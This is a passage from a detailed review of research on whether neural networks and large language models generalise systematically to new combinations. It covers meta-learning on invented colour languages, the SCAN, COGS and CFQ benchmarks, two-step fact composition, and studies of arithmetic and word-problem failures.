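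To test whether people already have these habits, Lake and colleagues asked 29 others to guess the meanings of seven invented instructions without seeing any examples. Seventeen gave answers in which each word had one colour, different words had different colours, and the colours came in the same order as the words. Lake and colleagues argue that such preferences usually help, since someone who treated every instruction as an indivisible whole would have no basis for generalising. They mislead when a word stands for a rule. People also relax them when they see contrary evidence. In a third experiment, participants became less inclined to give each word its own meaning as they saw more examples of two words sharing a meaning.

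### Content, order and competence

Human reasoning also depends on what an argument is about. In a classic puzzle, the Wason selection task, people see four cards and choose which to turn over to check a rule such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". Most choose wrongly, but they do much better when the rule is about something familiar, such as a minimum age for drinking beer, although the logic is the same. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) reproduced this advantage in both people and language models. Both were also more likely to accept an argument as valid if its conclusion was believable. A reasoner that responded only to the form of an argument would show neither effect.

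The order of the examples matters too. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2025) discusses an experiment in which people learned where coloured animals belonged on a grid, with colour fixing one coordinate and species the other. Participants studied nine of the 25 combinations and had to work out the other 16. When the examples came in blocks, such as all the animals of one colour together, 47 of 58 people generalised to the new combinations, compared with 36 of 60 when the order was random. In a different task, *Blocked training facilitates learning of multiple schemas* found that people learned poorly from mixed examples, while an ordinary recurrent network learned easily from them.

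A defender of systematic thought can reply that these are failures of performance, not competence. Linguists use "competence" for what a person knows and "performance" for what they do on a given occasion, when tiredness, distraction or limited memory can interfere. Goodale and Mascarenhas give the example of a person who stumbles over a sentence about Bill because of an unpleasant experience with someone of that name. The stumble is not evidence about the person's grasp of grammar.

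The distinction between competence and performance is reasonable, but it can excuse any error unless independent evidence shows that the error was only a slip. In the colour experiment, for example, forgetting is a poor excuse, because the study examples stayed on the screen during the test. Defenders of neural networks can use the same excuse. Performance can also overstate competence, when a shortcut happens to produce the right answer. A fair comparison requires testing people and networks on the same items and judging their errors in the same way.

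### Practice on 100,000 small languages

Lake and Baroni's 2023 paper in *Nature* compared people with a neural network. It reused the 2019 human results on the colour language, so these do not count as a second experiment. The new parts were the network, a small standard transformer with about 1.4 million parameters, and a training method called meta-learning for compositionality.

1. A program invents a grammar. It pairs four nonsense words with colours and makes up rules for three others.
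2. The program uses the grammar to produce 14 study examples and ten queries.
3. It joins a query and all the study examples into one long string, with markers between them. The network reads the string and produces a sequence of colours.
4. Training compares this sequence with the target and adjusts the weights slightly. Other strings come from other grammars, in which "dax" may be a different colour or a rule, so memorising its meaning is no use.
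5. After many passes through 100,000 such grammars, the researchers freeze the weights and test the network on the language that people had learned. They call this the gold grammar, and they had kept it out of the training.

For the item worked through above, the network's input would be "zup blicket wif kiki dax fep" along with the 14 study examples. Its weights don't encode that "zup" is yellow, so the network has to infer this and the three rules from the input. Irie and Lake (2024) explain the reasoning behind the method in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*. Ordinary training never rewards a network for combining old parts in new ways, so they think its failure to do so shows little about what networks can learn.

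The table gives the share of gold-grammar items that each learner got right. "Top answer" means the answer the network gives the highest probability, and "sampled" means an answer drawn at random according to the network's probabilities.

| Learner | Correct |
|---|---|
| People | 80.7% |
| Meta-trained network, best of ten runs, top answer | 100% |
| Same run, sampled answers | 82.4% |
| Average of the ten runs, top answer | 92.9% |
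| Same type of network trained only on the 14 examples | 0% |
| GPT-4, all queries together, examples sorted by length | 58% |
| GPT-4, one query at a time, examples sorted by length | 39% |
| GPT-4, all queries together, examples in random order | 14% |

The match between the network's 82.4% and people's 80.7% is less impressive than it looks, because Lake and Baroni wanted to model human behaviour, errors included, and gave the network a wrong target for a fifth of its training queries. These targets imitated human errors by translating word by word or mixing up the two sides of a rule. A version trained only on correct targets averaged 93.6% over its ten runs, which is more telling. This network had no built-in symbols or rules, and the same architecture had scored zero without the practice.

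GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, had no special training for the task. Its scores in the Lake and Baroni supplement depend heavily on how the task was presented. The 58% score came from a favourable set-up in which the order of the queries partly revealed how long the answers should be.

The method also worked on the "jump" test. Lake and Baroni shuffled the meanings of the verbs from one training episode to the next, and the error rate on new uses of "jump" fell from 99.27% to 0.22%. But the same network got every item wrong in a test that required longer outputs than it had produced in training. Lake and Baroni concluded that meta-learning works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, but does not by itself enable a standard network to generalise beyond them.

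### New questions in the same language

The gold-grammar test has only ten items. In June 2026 Goodale and Mascarenhas published a test of the best network trained on correct targets, the network that Lake and Baroni had described as perfectly systematic. They kept the gold grammar and its study examples but used Lake and Baroni's program to generate 100 new query strings. They tried each string with every assignment of words to colours. The network got 51 strings right under every assignment, 24 under some and 25 under none.

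One closely examined string has the form "red surround yellow after yellow thrice", where yellow is the held-out colour, which appears only by itself in the study examples. The correct answer is YELLOW YELLOW YELLOW RED YELLOW RED. The network was right in only 46% of 4,320 trials with different assignments, although it had mastered "yellow surround yellow after yellow thrice", which differs by one word. Another 24% of its answers fit a grouping of the words that the grammar rules out but a charitable marker might accept, and the rest fit no grouping.

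Accuracy on this string also depended on which colour was held out. It was 62% for green and 16% for yellow, although the colours are interchangeable in the grammar. Lake suggested by email that the fixed order of the study examples might be the cause. Shuffling the examples raised overall accuracy to 64%, but accuracy was still only 41% for yellow, compared with 76% for red.

Goodale and Mascarenhas then changed the rule "thrice" to other numbers of repetitions. All the rules in training had produced between two and eight colours. The network could learn to repeat a colour two to eight times, though less reliably as the number rose. It could not learn to repeat a colour nine times, or to output it just once. In those cases it could not even copy the answers to study examples in its input. When they trained a new network without any rules of length four, it could not reliably learn to repeat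 a colour four times, although its training had included rules of lengths three and five.

*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, by a group in Darmstadt, had already raised doubts. It found that in one of Lake and Baroni's own validation episodes, the network got only 41% of answers right and confused a word for "twice" with a word for "thrice". The group's later paper, *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues, 2026), examines what the network had practised. Of the 200 grammars that Lake and Baroni used for validation, 178 combined three forms of rule that had already occurred together in training, with new words and colours filled in. A high score on them shows that the network can put new words into familiar patterns.

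This would also explain why Lake and Baroni's networks got over 99% right on 26 rules that had never occurred in training. Each rule took two colour words and produced eight colours, so one study example showed the whole pattern and the network only had to substitute other colours. Willkomm and colleagues confirmed that their own copy of the network does well on such rules, but it did badly when a rule had an unfamiliar shape, for example when the rule word stood in a new position. It also failed when a single word stood for two colours. Its answers to longer queries were consistent with "dax" meaning BLUE YELLOW, but when given "dax" alone it produced only one colour.

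These failures do not contradict Lake and Baroni, who had warned about unpractised forms. Another test by Willkomm and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the 2023 claims. It uses two rules of a kind the network had practised. The rule f swaps what is on either side of it, and g leaves the order unchanged. The study examples showed both rules and both ways of combining them in pairs. The researchers then tested the network on chains that used f, g and f again, all within the lengths used in training.

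The network got none of these chains right. Yet when researchers tested it on the inner part alone, and separately on the outer step with the correct inner result filled in, it got both right in 98.8% of cases. It was like a pupil who knows that 3 × 4 is 12 and 2 + 12 is 14 but cannot do 2 + 3 × 4. Most of its wrong answers matched the result of using f for all three rules. The network handles each query separately, so it had no access to its correct answer for the inner part when processing the full chain.

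The remaining errors do not seem to occur because the network is too small. Willkomm and colleagues widened the network from 32 units to 128, which raised its validation score from 22.1% to 93.4%, but doubling the width again added only 2.1 points. Giving a network more study examples could even lower its score. One trained with 15 per episode fell from 88% to 41% when the number at test rose from 25 to 40, perhaps because the input had become longer than any in its training.

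### The missing human results

Neither group gave its new items to people. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would not fail as the network does, and it is hard to imagine someone who can learn "three times" and "five times" but not "four times", or who does worse because a circle is yellow. It is less clear that people would succeed on the long chains, because they got about a quarter of the combined items wrong in the original study, and some of the new strings may be harder. Willkomm and colleagues accept that their results do not refute the claim that the network errs where people err. Checking this would be fairly quick, since the original experiment took 30 people an average of 23 minutes each.

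Lake and Baroni appear to have published no reply to either 2026 paper. The closest thing is a 2024 position from Irie and Lake, who accept that meta-learning is limited by how poorly networks generalise outside their training distribution, and suggest training larger models on more varied problems. That might fix the failures on rules that repeat something once or nine times. Willkomm and colleagues counter that training on the failed chains would add one more familiar pattern without giving the network the ability to derive new ones. Their tests could settle this disagreement. If a network trained on a wider range of grammars still fails on chains that were not in its training, the extra training has not taught it to derive new patterns.

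Goodale and Mascarenhas also object that good behaviour alone doesn't explain systematicity, as with their four-sentence language. This objection would stand even if the network got everything right. Lake and Baroni show that their training produces systematic answers to certain items, but not why it must. A typical run also did worse than the best one.

Lake and Baroni note that infants cannot yet compose functions as adults do, and suggest that children may become systematic because daily life keeps giving them new words to use in new combinations. If every childhood provides this practice, it could explain why every adult is systematic. But Irie and Lake knew of no successful network that had learned this way from experience like a child's in kind or amount.

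### Shapes instead of words

Mondorf and colleagues extended the method beyond language with Compositional-ARC, which they presented in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Each puzzle shows coloured objects on a 10 × 10 grid before and after a change. An object's shape, its colour and the presence of a particular neighbour can each trigger a different change. In one puzzle, the shape triggers a clockwise rotation, the colour a step to the right and the neighbour an extension to the left.

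The solver sees six examples of single changes and six of paired changes, then has to draw the result for an object that calls for all three changes. Mondorf and colleagues trained a transformer with 5.7 million parameters on about 83,000 such episodes and tested it on combinations of three changes that did not appear in its training data.

| Model | Shown the three changes together | Had to combine them |
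|---|---|---|
| Meta-trained network | 99.92% | 78.26% |
| GPT-4o | 22.28% | 0.99% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 30.08% | 2.66% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 64.04% | 0.53% |
| 8-billion-parameter puzzle model | 95.71% | 0.70% |
| Same model, extra training on the study examples | not tested | 78.20% |

The middle column is a control in which the models saw three examples of the full combination and only had to repeat it on a new grid. OpenAI's o3-mini did this nearly two-thirds of the time, so trouble reading grids doesn't fully explain its 0.53% on the harder task. In over 30% of its errors, it applied one change and left out the other two.

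The comparison still favours the small network, which was trained on tens of thousands of puzzles in exactly this format. The general-purpose models had no such training. They also all came out by early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The last two rows of the table suggest how much training on the format matters. The larger puzzle model, which had won a 2024 competition on similar puzzles, rose from almost nothing to 78.20% after a little further training on the study examples.

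The small network averaged 86.73% over four ways of splitting the puzzles into training and test sets. When Mondorf and colleagues removed the examples of single changes, the average fell only to 75.27%. When they removed the pairs instead, it fell to 21.01%, with large differences between the four splits. The network had mostly been extending combinations it could see in the study examples. It usually failed when it had to build a combination from single changes alone, a task closer to what systematic generalisation is supposed to mean.

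## How do networks trained from scratch fail on new combinations?

Researchers can rarely tell which combinations are new to a large language model, but they can with a small network trained from scratch, because they start it from random weights and choose all of its training examples.

*The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) replaced words in tests of new combinations with words that pretrained models had not seen. The pretrained models did much worse, while networks trained from scratch did about as well as before. Some of the pretrained models' earlier success therefore seems to have come from already knowing the words.

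The best-known tests for small networks are SCAN, COGS and CFQ, which date from 2018 to 2020. The first scores on these tests are now out of date, but researchers still use the tests. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026), for example, used all three.

### New uses for a known word

The "jump twice" example comes from SCAN, the full set of commands. Lake and Baroni tested 180 recurrent network designs on it. The table gives the best design's average score on each test.

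| Test | Missing from training | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | a random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| "Turn left" | all longer commands with "turn left" | 90.3% |
| Length | all commands that need more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| "Jump" | all longer commands with "jump" | 1.2% |

The "turn left" test was far easier than the "jump" test, though the two look alike. The action for "turn left" is also part of the answers to other commands, such as "walk left", so the networks could learn from the training data where it goes in a longer answer. The action JUMP appeared only as the whole answer to "jump". The networks needed many examples to learn how to use "jump" in longer commands. When Lake and Baroni added eight different ones to the training data, the score rose to 38.3%, and with 32 it reached 88.4%.

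Even the successes were uneven. One network in the "turn left" test could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". On the length test, networks failed partly because they ended their answers at the wrong point. The best network's score rose from 20.8% to 60.2% when Lake and Baroni gave it the correct length of each answer.

Other researchers soon improved on these scores, often by changing the network's design. One design built in the assumption that verbs are interchangeable. Kim and Linzen (2020) report in *COGS* that it solved all of SCAN's single-word tests, but that progress on the length test remained minimal. This fix is closely suited to the test, because the designer supplied the fact about "jump" that the training data leaves out. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) made a less specific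 change, processing a word's grammatical role separately from its meaning, and did much better than earlier recurrent networks. Convolutional networks, which process neighbouring words together, improved too, but Hupkes and colleagues note that their errors were unsystematic, so they had not fully mastered any of the rules.

Changing the data also worked. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026) describes a 2022 experiment that added more verbs to SCAN, after which ordinary networks could generalise to "jump". Training on only the three other verbs in the original SCAN does little to make a network treat verbs as a category. Meta-learning that shuffled the verbs' meanings had a similar effect to adding verbs, and large language models later solved SCAN with suitable prompts.

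SCAN was thus a poor measure of progress on the problem. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation. Lake and Baroni themselves had warned that special copying mechanisms might solve SCAN without helping with anything else.

### New places for a known phrase

Kim and Linzen designed COGS as a test closer to natural language. A network translates English sentences into a logical notation. "A hedgehog ate the cake" becomes `* cake(x4); hedgehog(x1) AND eat.agent(x2, x1) AND eat.theme(x2, x4)`. The numbers are the positions of the words, counting from zero, and the asterisk stands for "the".

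COGS has 21 kinds of new combination, 18 lexical and three structural. In a lexical case, a known word appears in a new role. For example, "hedgehog" appears only as a subject in training and as an object in the test. In one structural case, a whole type of phrase appears in a new place. The training data has phrases like "the cake on the plate" only as objects ("Noah ate the cake on the plate"), and the test uses them as subjects ("The cake on the table burned"). The other two nest clauses or phrases more deeply than in training.

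Networks trained on about 24,000 examples scored 96–99% on ordinary test sentences but 16–35% on the new combinations, with a transformer scoring highest. Almost all the correct answers were on lexical cases, which *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) compares to filling in fixed templates. On the structural cases, every network scored at or near zero. A transformer with five times as many parameters did no better. Giving the networks 100 examples of each key word instead of one helped only with the lexical cases.

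The notation caused part of these failures, so they are weaker evidence than they first seemed that transformers cannot recombine structures. *ReCOGS* (2023) showed that incidental details of the format strongly affect scores. The training sentences never attach a phrase like "on the plate" to the subject, so the symbol x1 never appears with such a phrase, and a network can learn this accident as a rule. Adding filler words such as "um" and changing the word order to break up such patterns raised the score on the "cake on the table" case from 0% to 20.5%.

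*ReCOGS* also added another type of phrase to the training data, as in "a man painting the spaceship". Moisio and colleagues repeated this experiment and added versions in which the new phrases appeared only in subjects. They also varied whether the notation gave the new phrases their own symbol or the one already used for phrases like "on the plate".

| Training data | Score on "The cake on the table burned" |
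|---|---|
| Original COGS | 0.0% |
| "Painting" phrases in subjects and objects, own symbol | 32.0% |
| "Painting" phrases in subjects only, own symbol | 0.2% |
| "Painting" phrases in subjects and objects, shared symbol | 83.8% |
| "Painting" phrases in subjects only, shared symbol | 81.8% |

The last two scores are high because the shared symbol makes "painting" behave like another preposition, so the training data shows the structure that the test was supposed to hold out. The 32.0% score is more interesting, although it varied greatly between runs. Moisio and colleagues think the network did better because it was trained on one type of phrase in both positions, which is evidence that noun phrases in general can go in either. When the new phrases appeared only in subjects, less in the training data connected them with the "cake on the plate" phrases, which appeared only in objects.

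They call the number of ways to build a given type of phrase its "type diversity", and found that increasing it helps equally with lexical and structural cases. Enlarging the original training set by 60% with examples that had the same structures but different words made essentially no difference. If they are right, the zeros on COGS were due more to how few structures the training data contained than to the design of the transformer.

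Some researchers think the structural cases are unfair, because nothing in the training data indicates that the longer phrases can be subjects. Moisio and colleagues reply that people easily understand sentences whose subjects have a structure they have never encountered. This is true, but people can draw on years of other English, which a network trained only on COGS lacks.

### The same parts in different proportions

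SCAN and COGS hold out combinations that their designers picked by hand. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) wanted a general measure of how new a test's combinations are. Their dataset, CFQ, has 239,357 questions about films, people and companies, and a network has to translate each question into a database query.

A program divides the questions into a training set and a test set, trying to keep each part equally common in both while making the combinations as different as possible. If p is a part's share of the training set and q its share of the test set, the divergence for parts is 1 minus the sum of p^α × q^(1−α) over all the parts. The divergence is 0 if the shares are the same in both sets and 1 if the sets have no parts in common. The program calculates the divergence for combinations in the same way, but uses α = 0.1 instead of 0.5,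 because whether a combination occurs in training at all matters more than how often it occurs.

Suppose the training questions are "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and the test questions are "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?". Each verb and each question form is equally frequent in both sets, so the divergence of the parts is 0. The training set pairs "who" with "direct" and "did" with "produce", while the test set has the opposite pairs. Each pair is therefore missing from one of the sets, which makes every product in the sum zero and the divergence of the pairs 1. If the two sets shared one of their two pairs, the sum would be 0.5^0.1 × 0.5^0.9 = 0.5, and the divergence would be 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

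In the hardest versions of CFQ, the divergence between the training and test sets is at most 0.02 for parts and about 0.7 for combinations. Three types of network scored 97–99% on a random split and 15–19% on these versions. They often ignored part of the question, such as "female" in a question about a female Spanish film producer. Splitting SCAN the same way lowered scores from nearly 100% to between 1% and 6%.

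*-CFQ* (2020) reports that accuracy also fell with divergence in networks designed specifically for compositional generalisation, including one developed for SCAN. At that point, fixes for one test did not remove the difficulty in another. But Kim and Linzen point out that a statistical split may not correspond to any principled difference in language. Moisio and colleagues also find it hard to reconcile the importance of divergence with their own evidence that variety in the training data helps.

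### Joining two facts

In all three tests, the network translates something it has just read. Language models also have to combine facts stored in their weights. To name the birthplace of a man's wife without writing out the intermediate step, a model has to recall who the wife is and then where she was born.

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, studied this with 2,000 invented entities and 20 facts about each, or 40,000 in all. They trained an eight-layer transformer on every fact individually and on about 274,000 two-step questions, but kept 5% of the facts out of those questions.

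After 14,000 training steps, the network had learned over 99% of its training examples. Its score on new two-step questions was still no higher than 9.2%, even when both facts had appeared in other two-step questions. Wang and colleagues kept training it on the same data, and after roughly 50 times as many steps, its score on these questions was almost perfect. This late change from memorising to generalising is called grokking. On questions that joined two of the set-aside facts, the score stayed at zero even after two million steps. More data and larger networks did not change this.

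To see how the network worked, Wang and colleagues replaced its internal state at one point with the state from a different question and checked whether the answer changed. They found that the lower layers look up the first fact (the wife) and the upper layers use the result to look up the second (her birthplace). This circuit grows stronger during grokking, which they attribute to its needing less storage than memorising. Storing every fact and every two-step answer would take about 314,000 entries, while the circuit needs at most two copies of each fact, one in the lower layers and one in the upper, or 80,000 entries. The training method penalises large weights, so over time it favours the solution that stores less.

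The same circuit explains the failure. Training stores a fact in the upper layers only if the fact was the second step of some training question. The set-aside facts were never used this way, so they are stored only in the lower layers, where they are unavailable for the second step. Marcus's network failed to copy a final 1 for much the same reason.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, confirmed this by testing the two positions separately. Their network eventually learned to answer questions in which only the first fact had been set aside, but its accuracy stayed near chance when the second fact had been set aside.

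The failure depends on the task as well as the network. Wang and colleagues also trained a transformer to compare two entities, for example by age, and it succeeded even with set-aside facts. Neither fact depends on the other in that task, so the network can look up both in its lower layers.

If the problem is that the second step cannot reach facts in the lower layers, running the same layers twice should help. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) did this with a four-layer transformer, which learned to combine set-aside facts. An ordinary eight-layer transformer using the same amount of computation stayed at zero. Zhang and colleagues also got much better results from looping. This fix is more general than building interchangeable verbs into a network for SCAN, because it only makes the same stored facts available at both steps and adds no information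 about the entities.

### Facts learned later

A looped network can combine facts that were in its training data from the start, but people can also use a fact they have just learned. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a looped network can do the same by teaching 2,000 new facts to one that had already grokked.

The network could use a new fact as the first step and an old fact as the second. It failed when the new fact was the second step, even though it had correctly identified the intermediate entity. The circuit had therefore transferred only in part, and to succeed the network needed either another long period of training or many more examples that used the new facts in combination. A person who knows who someone's wife is and then learns her birthplace can combine the two facts without practice.

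He and colleagues also found that grokking is neither necessary nor sufficient for the circuit to form. When they added two-step questions that used the set-aside facts in both positions, a network formed the circuit within 300,000 steps, instead of about a million. When they added questions with those facts only in the second position, the network's test scores showed the same late rise as in grokking, but it reached its answers without finding the intermediate entity. Afterwards it could memorise new facts but not combine them with old ones. Scores on the original test had not revealed this difference.

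### When the parts interfere with each other

Qi, Ye and Bian argued in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?* (September 2026) that even these tests are too simple. In SCAN, the command spells out which actions to take, and one action hardly affects another. Many studies also use longer sequences as their main test, although a combination can be new without being longer.

In their alternative, TranSGrid, a network receives two 6 × 6 boards of digits and must produce a series of actions that turns the first into the second. An action might shift a row or rotate a small block, and a later action can partly undo an earlier one. Any series that works counts as correct. Qi and colleagues trained seven transformers on 30 million randomly generated puzzles with solutions of up to nine actions. They tested the networks on similar random puzzles and on TranSGrid, which includes more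 sets of actions that largely cancel out. The table gives the scores of the largest network, which had 88 million parameters.

| Test | Solved |
|---|---|
| New random puzzles | 79.6% |
| TranSGrid | 55.3% |
| TranSGrid, hardest third | 15.8% |
| TranSGrid, actions mostly kept from interfering | 78.4% |
| TranSGrid, all actions but the last supplied | 65.3% |

Most puzzles in the hardest third need more than nine actions, so that score partly reflects length. But the gap between TranSGrid and the random puzzles was also large for puzzles no longer than those in training. Keeping the actions apart closed this gap almost completely, which is good evidence that interference caused much of the difficulty. Qi and colleagues draw the same conclusion about supplying the actions, but the evidence for that is weaker, because the largest network reached the level of the random puzzles only when it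 could make eight attempts at each puzzle.

The critique shows that a network could score perfectly on SCAN and still be bad at choosing actions that affect each other, as most practical plans require. But TranSGrid may not measure systematic generalisation, in the sense of handling a given new combination correctly, because the network also has to find the right combination among a huge number of possibilities. It could fail because it searches badly, even if it correctly predicts what each combination does.

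### From small networks to large ones

A failure on a toy task shows only that a particular design, trained in a particular way on particular data, did not learn the task, whereas a single success refutes the claim that neural networks cannot do it. For example, the structural cases in COGS looked like a limit of transformers until researchers changed the training sentences.

Large language models are bigger than these networks and are also trained on more varied data. In *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, Orhan (2021) found that pretraining improved generalisation on SCAN and COGS even when the pretraining data contained only other languages or computer code. Familiarity with English can't explain this, so the networks must have learned something more general. Pretraining on protein sequences mostly made the results worse. Low scores from networks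 trained from scratch are therefore a poor guide to how often a large model will fail.

Toy experiments are more useful for finding out why a network fails, because researchers can change one thing at a time and look inside the network. Wang and colleagues accept that their set-up is some distance from practice, but their explanation leads to a prediction about larger models. If a transformer does not reuse its layers, and a fact appears in its training data only on its own, the model should be able to state the fact when asked directly but have trouble using it as the second step of a question it must answer without writing out the first step.

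## Do large language models fail on new combinations, and what do the failures show?

Large language models have failed many tests that seem to require only combining familiar parts. Such a failure can mean that the model lacks the ability, that it has the ability but uses it unreliably, or that the test is flawed. The best-known examples date from 2022 to 2025 and involve facts, multiplication, school word problems and puzzles. All the scores in this section come from models that are older or much smaller than the leading ones of late 2026, so they are an outdated guide to what AI can do, but they are still useful for working out what a failure means.

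### Two facts in one question

A model may correctly answer that Hamlet is from Denmark and that the capital of Denmark is Copenhagen, but give the wrong answer when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. Press and colleagues named this the compositionality gap in 2022, after finding it in OpenAI's GPT-3 models. The gap is the share of combined questions that a model gets wrong, among those for which it gets both single questions right. If a model gets both single questions right in 100 cases and answers 60 of the combined questions correctly, its gap is 40%.

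*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) measured the gap in newer models. The tasks included giving the birth year of a book's author and translating the opposite of a word into Spanish. The table gives averages over four such tasks.

| Change of model | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters | 72% | 39% |
| OLMo 2, from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters | 74% | 49% |
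| DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering | 41% | 31% |
| GPT-4o to o4-mini, which reasons before answering | 49% | 18% |

Increasing model size helped less and less, and the gap did not shrink at all between Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters and a 405-billion-parameter version that had extra training in following instructions. Khandelwal and Pavlick can't tell why o4-mini did so much better than GPT-4o, because both models are proprietary and can use tools.

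Small models still sometimes fail to combine facts that they can recall separately. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 20 pairs of facts. Each model correctly answered at least 39 of the 40 single questions, but only 11 to 14 of the 20 combined ones, depending on the model and the wording. The models typically gave the intermediate answer, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) tested models on two-step questions across languages, and they failed up to 18% of the combined questions despite answering both parts correctly.

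Zhang and colleagues review studies of what happens inside the models. Often the early layers find the linking item (Denmark), but the later layers don't use it. The experiments on small networks predict this failure for facts that were never used as a second step in training. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) reports an extreme case, using questions such as "What is the birthday of X's friend?" about a held-out set of people. In most of the experiments, models rarely answered these correctly even when they could name the friend and give the friend's birthday.

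A right answer doesn't show that a model combined two facts, either. Khandelwal and Pavlick decoded the internal states of a small Llama 3 model, layer by layer. When the model gave the Spanish for a word's opposite, the English opposite usually appeared first, but when it gave the birth year of a film's director, the director usually didn't appear at all. The model seems to have gone straight from the film to the year. Whether the intermediate item appeared was only weakly related to accuracy. A narrowing gap could therefore mean that models have become better at combining facts or that they have learned more direct links.

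### Multiplication from remembered pieces

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested language models on tasks that break down into simple steps. To work out 7 × 49 by hand, one multiplies 7 by 9 to get 63, writes down the 3 and carries the 6. One then multiplies 7 by 4 to get 28 and adds the 6 to get 34, so the answer is 343. Longer numbers need more steps but no new kinds of step. Without special training, ChatGPT got 55% of three-digit by three-digit products right, and GPT-4 got 59%. Scores fell to almost zero as the numbers grew longer. Another task was a logic puzzle in which the solver uses clues to work out who lives in each of several houses and which pet they keep. The same happened there as the number of houses and details increased.

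Dziri and colleagues then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication questions. It became almost perfect on new questions of the sizes it was trained on but failed on larger ones. Training it on the written working as well as the answers didn't fix this. They also kept training long after its scores had levelled off, at a cost of $90,000, but saw no sign of grokking.

Their explanation is that the models match fragments of solutions they have seen. They drew each calculation as a graph that links every intermediate number to the numbers it came from. A fragment is one of these numbers and everything that led to it, such as the carried 6 in the example and the 7 and 9 that produced it. The fragments needed for test questions the model got right had appeared in training much more often than those needed for questions it got wrong. The written working was also a poor guide to how the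 model reached its answers. In four-digit by two-digit questions, 82.3% of its correct answers had at least one mistake in the working.

The evidence on fragments is a correlation, and Dziri and colleagues had no access to the models' internal states. A model could produce the same pattern if it had learned the general method but carried it out more accurately on steps it had been trained on. The failure on larger numbers is stronger evidence that GPT-3 had not learned the method, since it had been trained on every kind of step. But Dziri and colleagues note that they lacked the budget and access to train the largest models of the time in the same way.

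### Word problems with the details changed

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems, into templates. They filled each template with 50 different sets of names and numbers, which left the reasoning the same. They also made harder versions by adding clauses that required more calculation, and another version by adding a clause that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer.

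In one of these, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini and the smaller Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the 25 models.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two more relevant clauses | An irrelevant clause |
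|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

There is only weak evidence that models fail when just the names and numbers in a problem change. The scores of GPT-4o and Llama 3 barely changed, and Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the drops are not statistically significant under assumptions that some critics prefer. Adding relevant clauses lowered the small models' scores sharply but hardly affected o1-preview's.

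Every model did worse with the irrelevant clauses. Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models match patterns from training data in which nearly every detail matters, and so turn any statement into an operation. But the right answers to some of their questions are debatable. One asks how much more ten loaves at $9 cost than ten muffins at $3, "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The intended answer is $60. OpenAI's models left out the donated items and answered $39, and a person might do the same, since people don't usually add a condition that makes no difference. The kiwi question doesn't have this ambiguity, but it tests something slightly different from systematic generalisation, because the solver has to leave out part of the question.

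Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, looked for the source of this failure inside Llama 3.3, an 80-layer model from 2024. They wrote new irrelevant clauses because the original ones were not public. These clauses lowered the score from 95.0% to 78.0%, even though the model wrote out its steps. Harmless clauses containing the same numbers lowered the score only to 89.8%.

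Qu and Gomes found that the model works in stages. By layer 22 it has dropped the names and other details of the story, by layer 36 it has chosen which operations to use, and at layer 40 it brings in the numbers. The remaining layers do the arithmetic. They then took questions the model had got wrong and replaced its internal state with the state from a version of the same question that had a harmless clause. Up to layer 22, this fully restored the probability of the right answer, but by layer 36 it made almost no difference. The irrelevant clause therefore disrupts the choice of operations, not the reading or the arithmetic.

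They identified 134 attention heads (separate units of the attention mechanism) that tended to counteract the distraction, all in the layers that choose the operations. Doubling the output of these heads corrected 51% of the failures, compared with 19% for a similar number of random heads elsewhere. Because this crude adjustment fixed so many answers without new training, the model probably could already ignore the clause but did not do so reliably.

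### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published the most widely disputed of these studies, *The Illusion of Thinking*, in June 2025. They tested models that reason at length before answering, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on four kinds of puzzle that can be made larger without changing the rules. They ran each model 25 times at each size.

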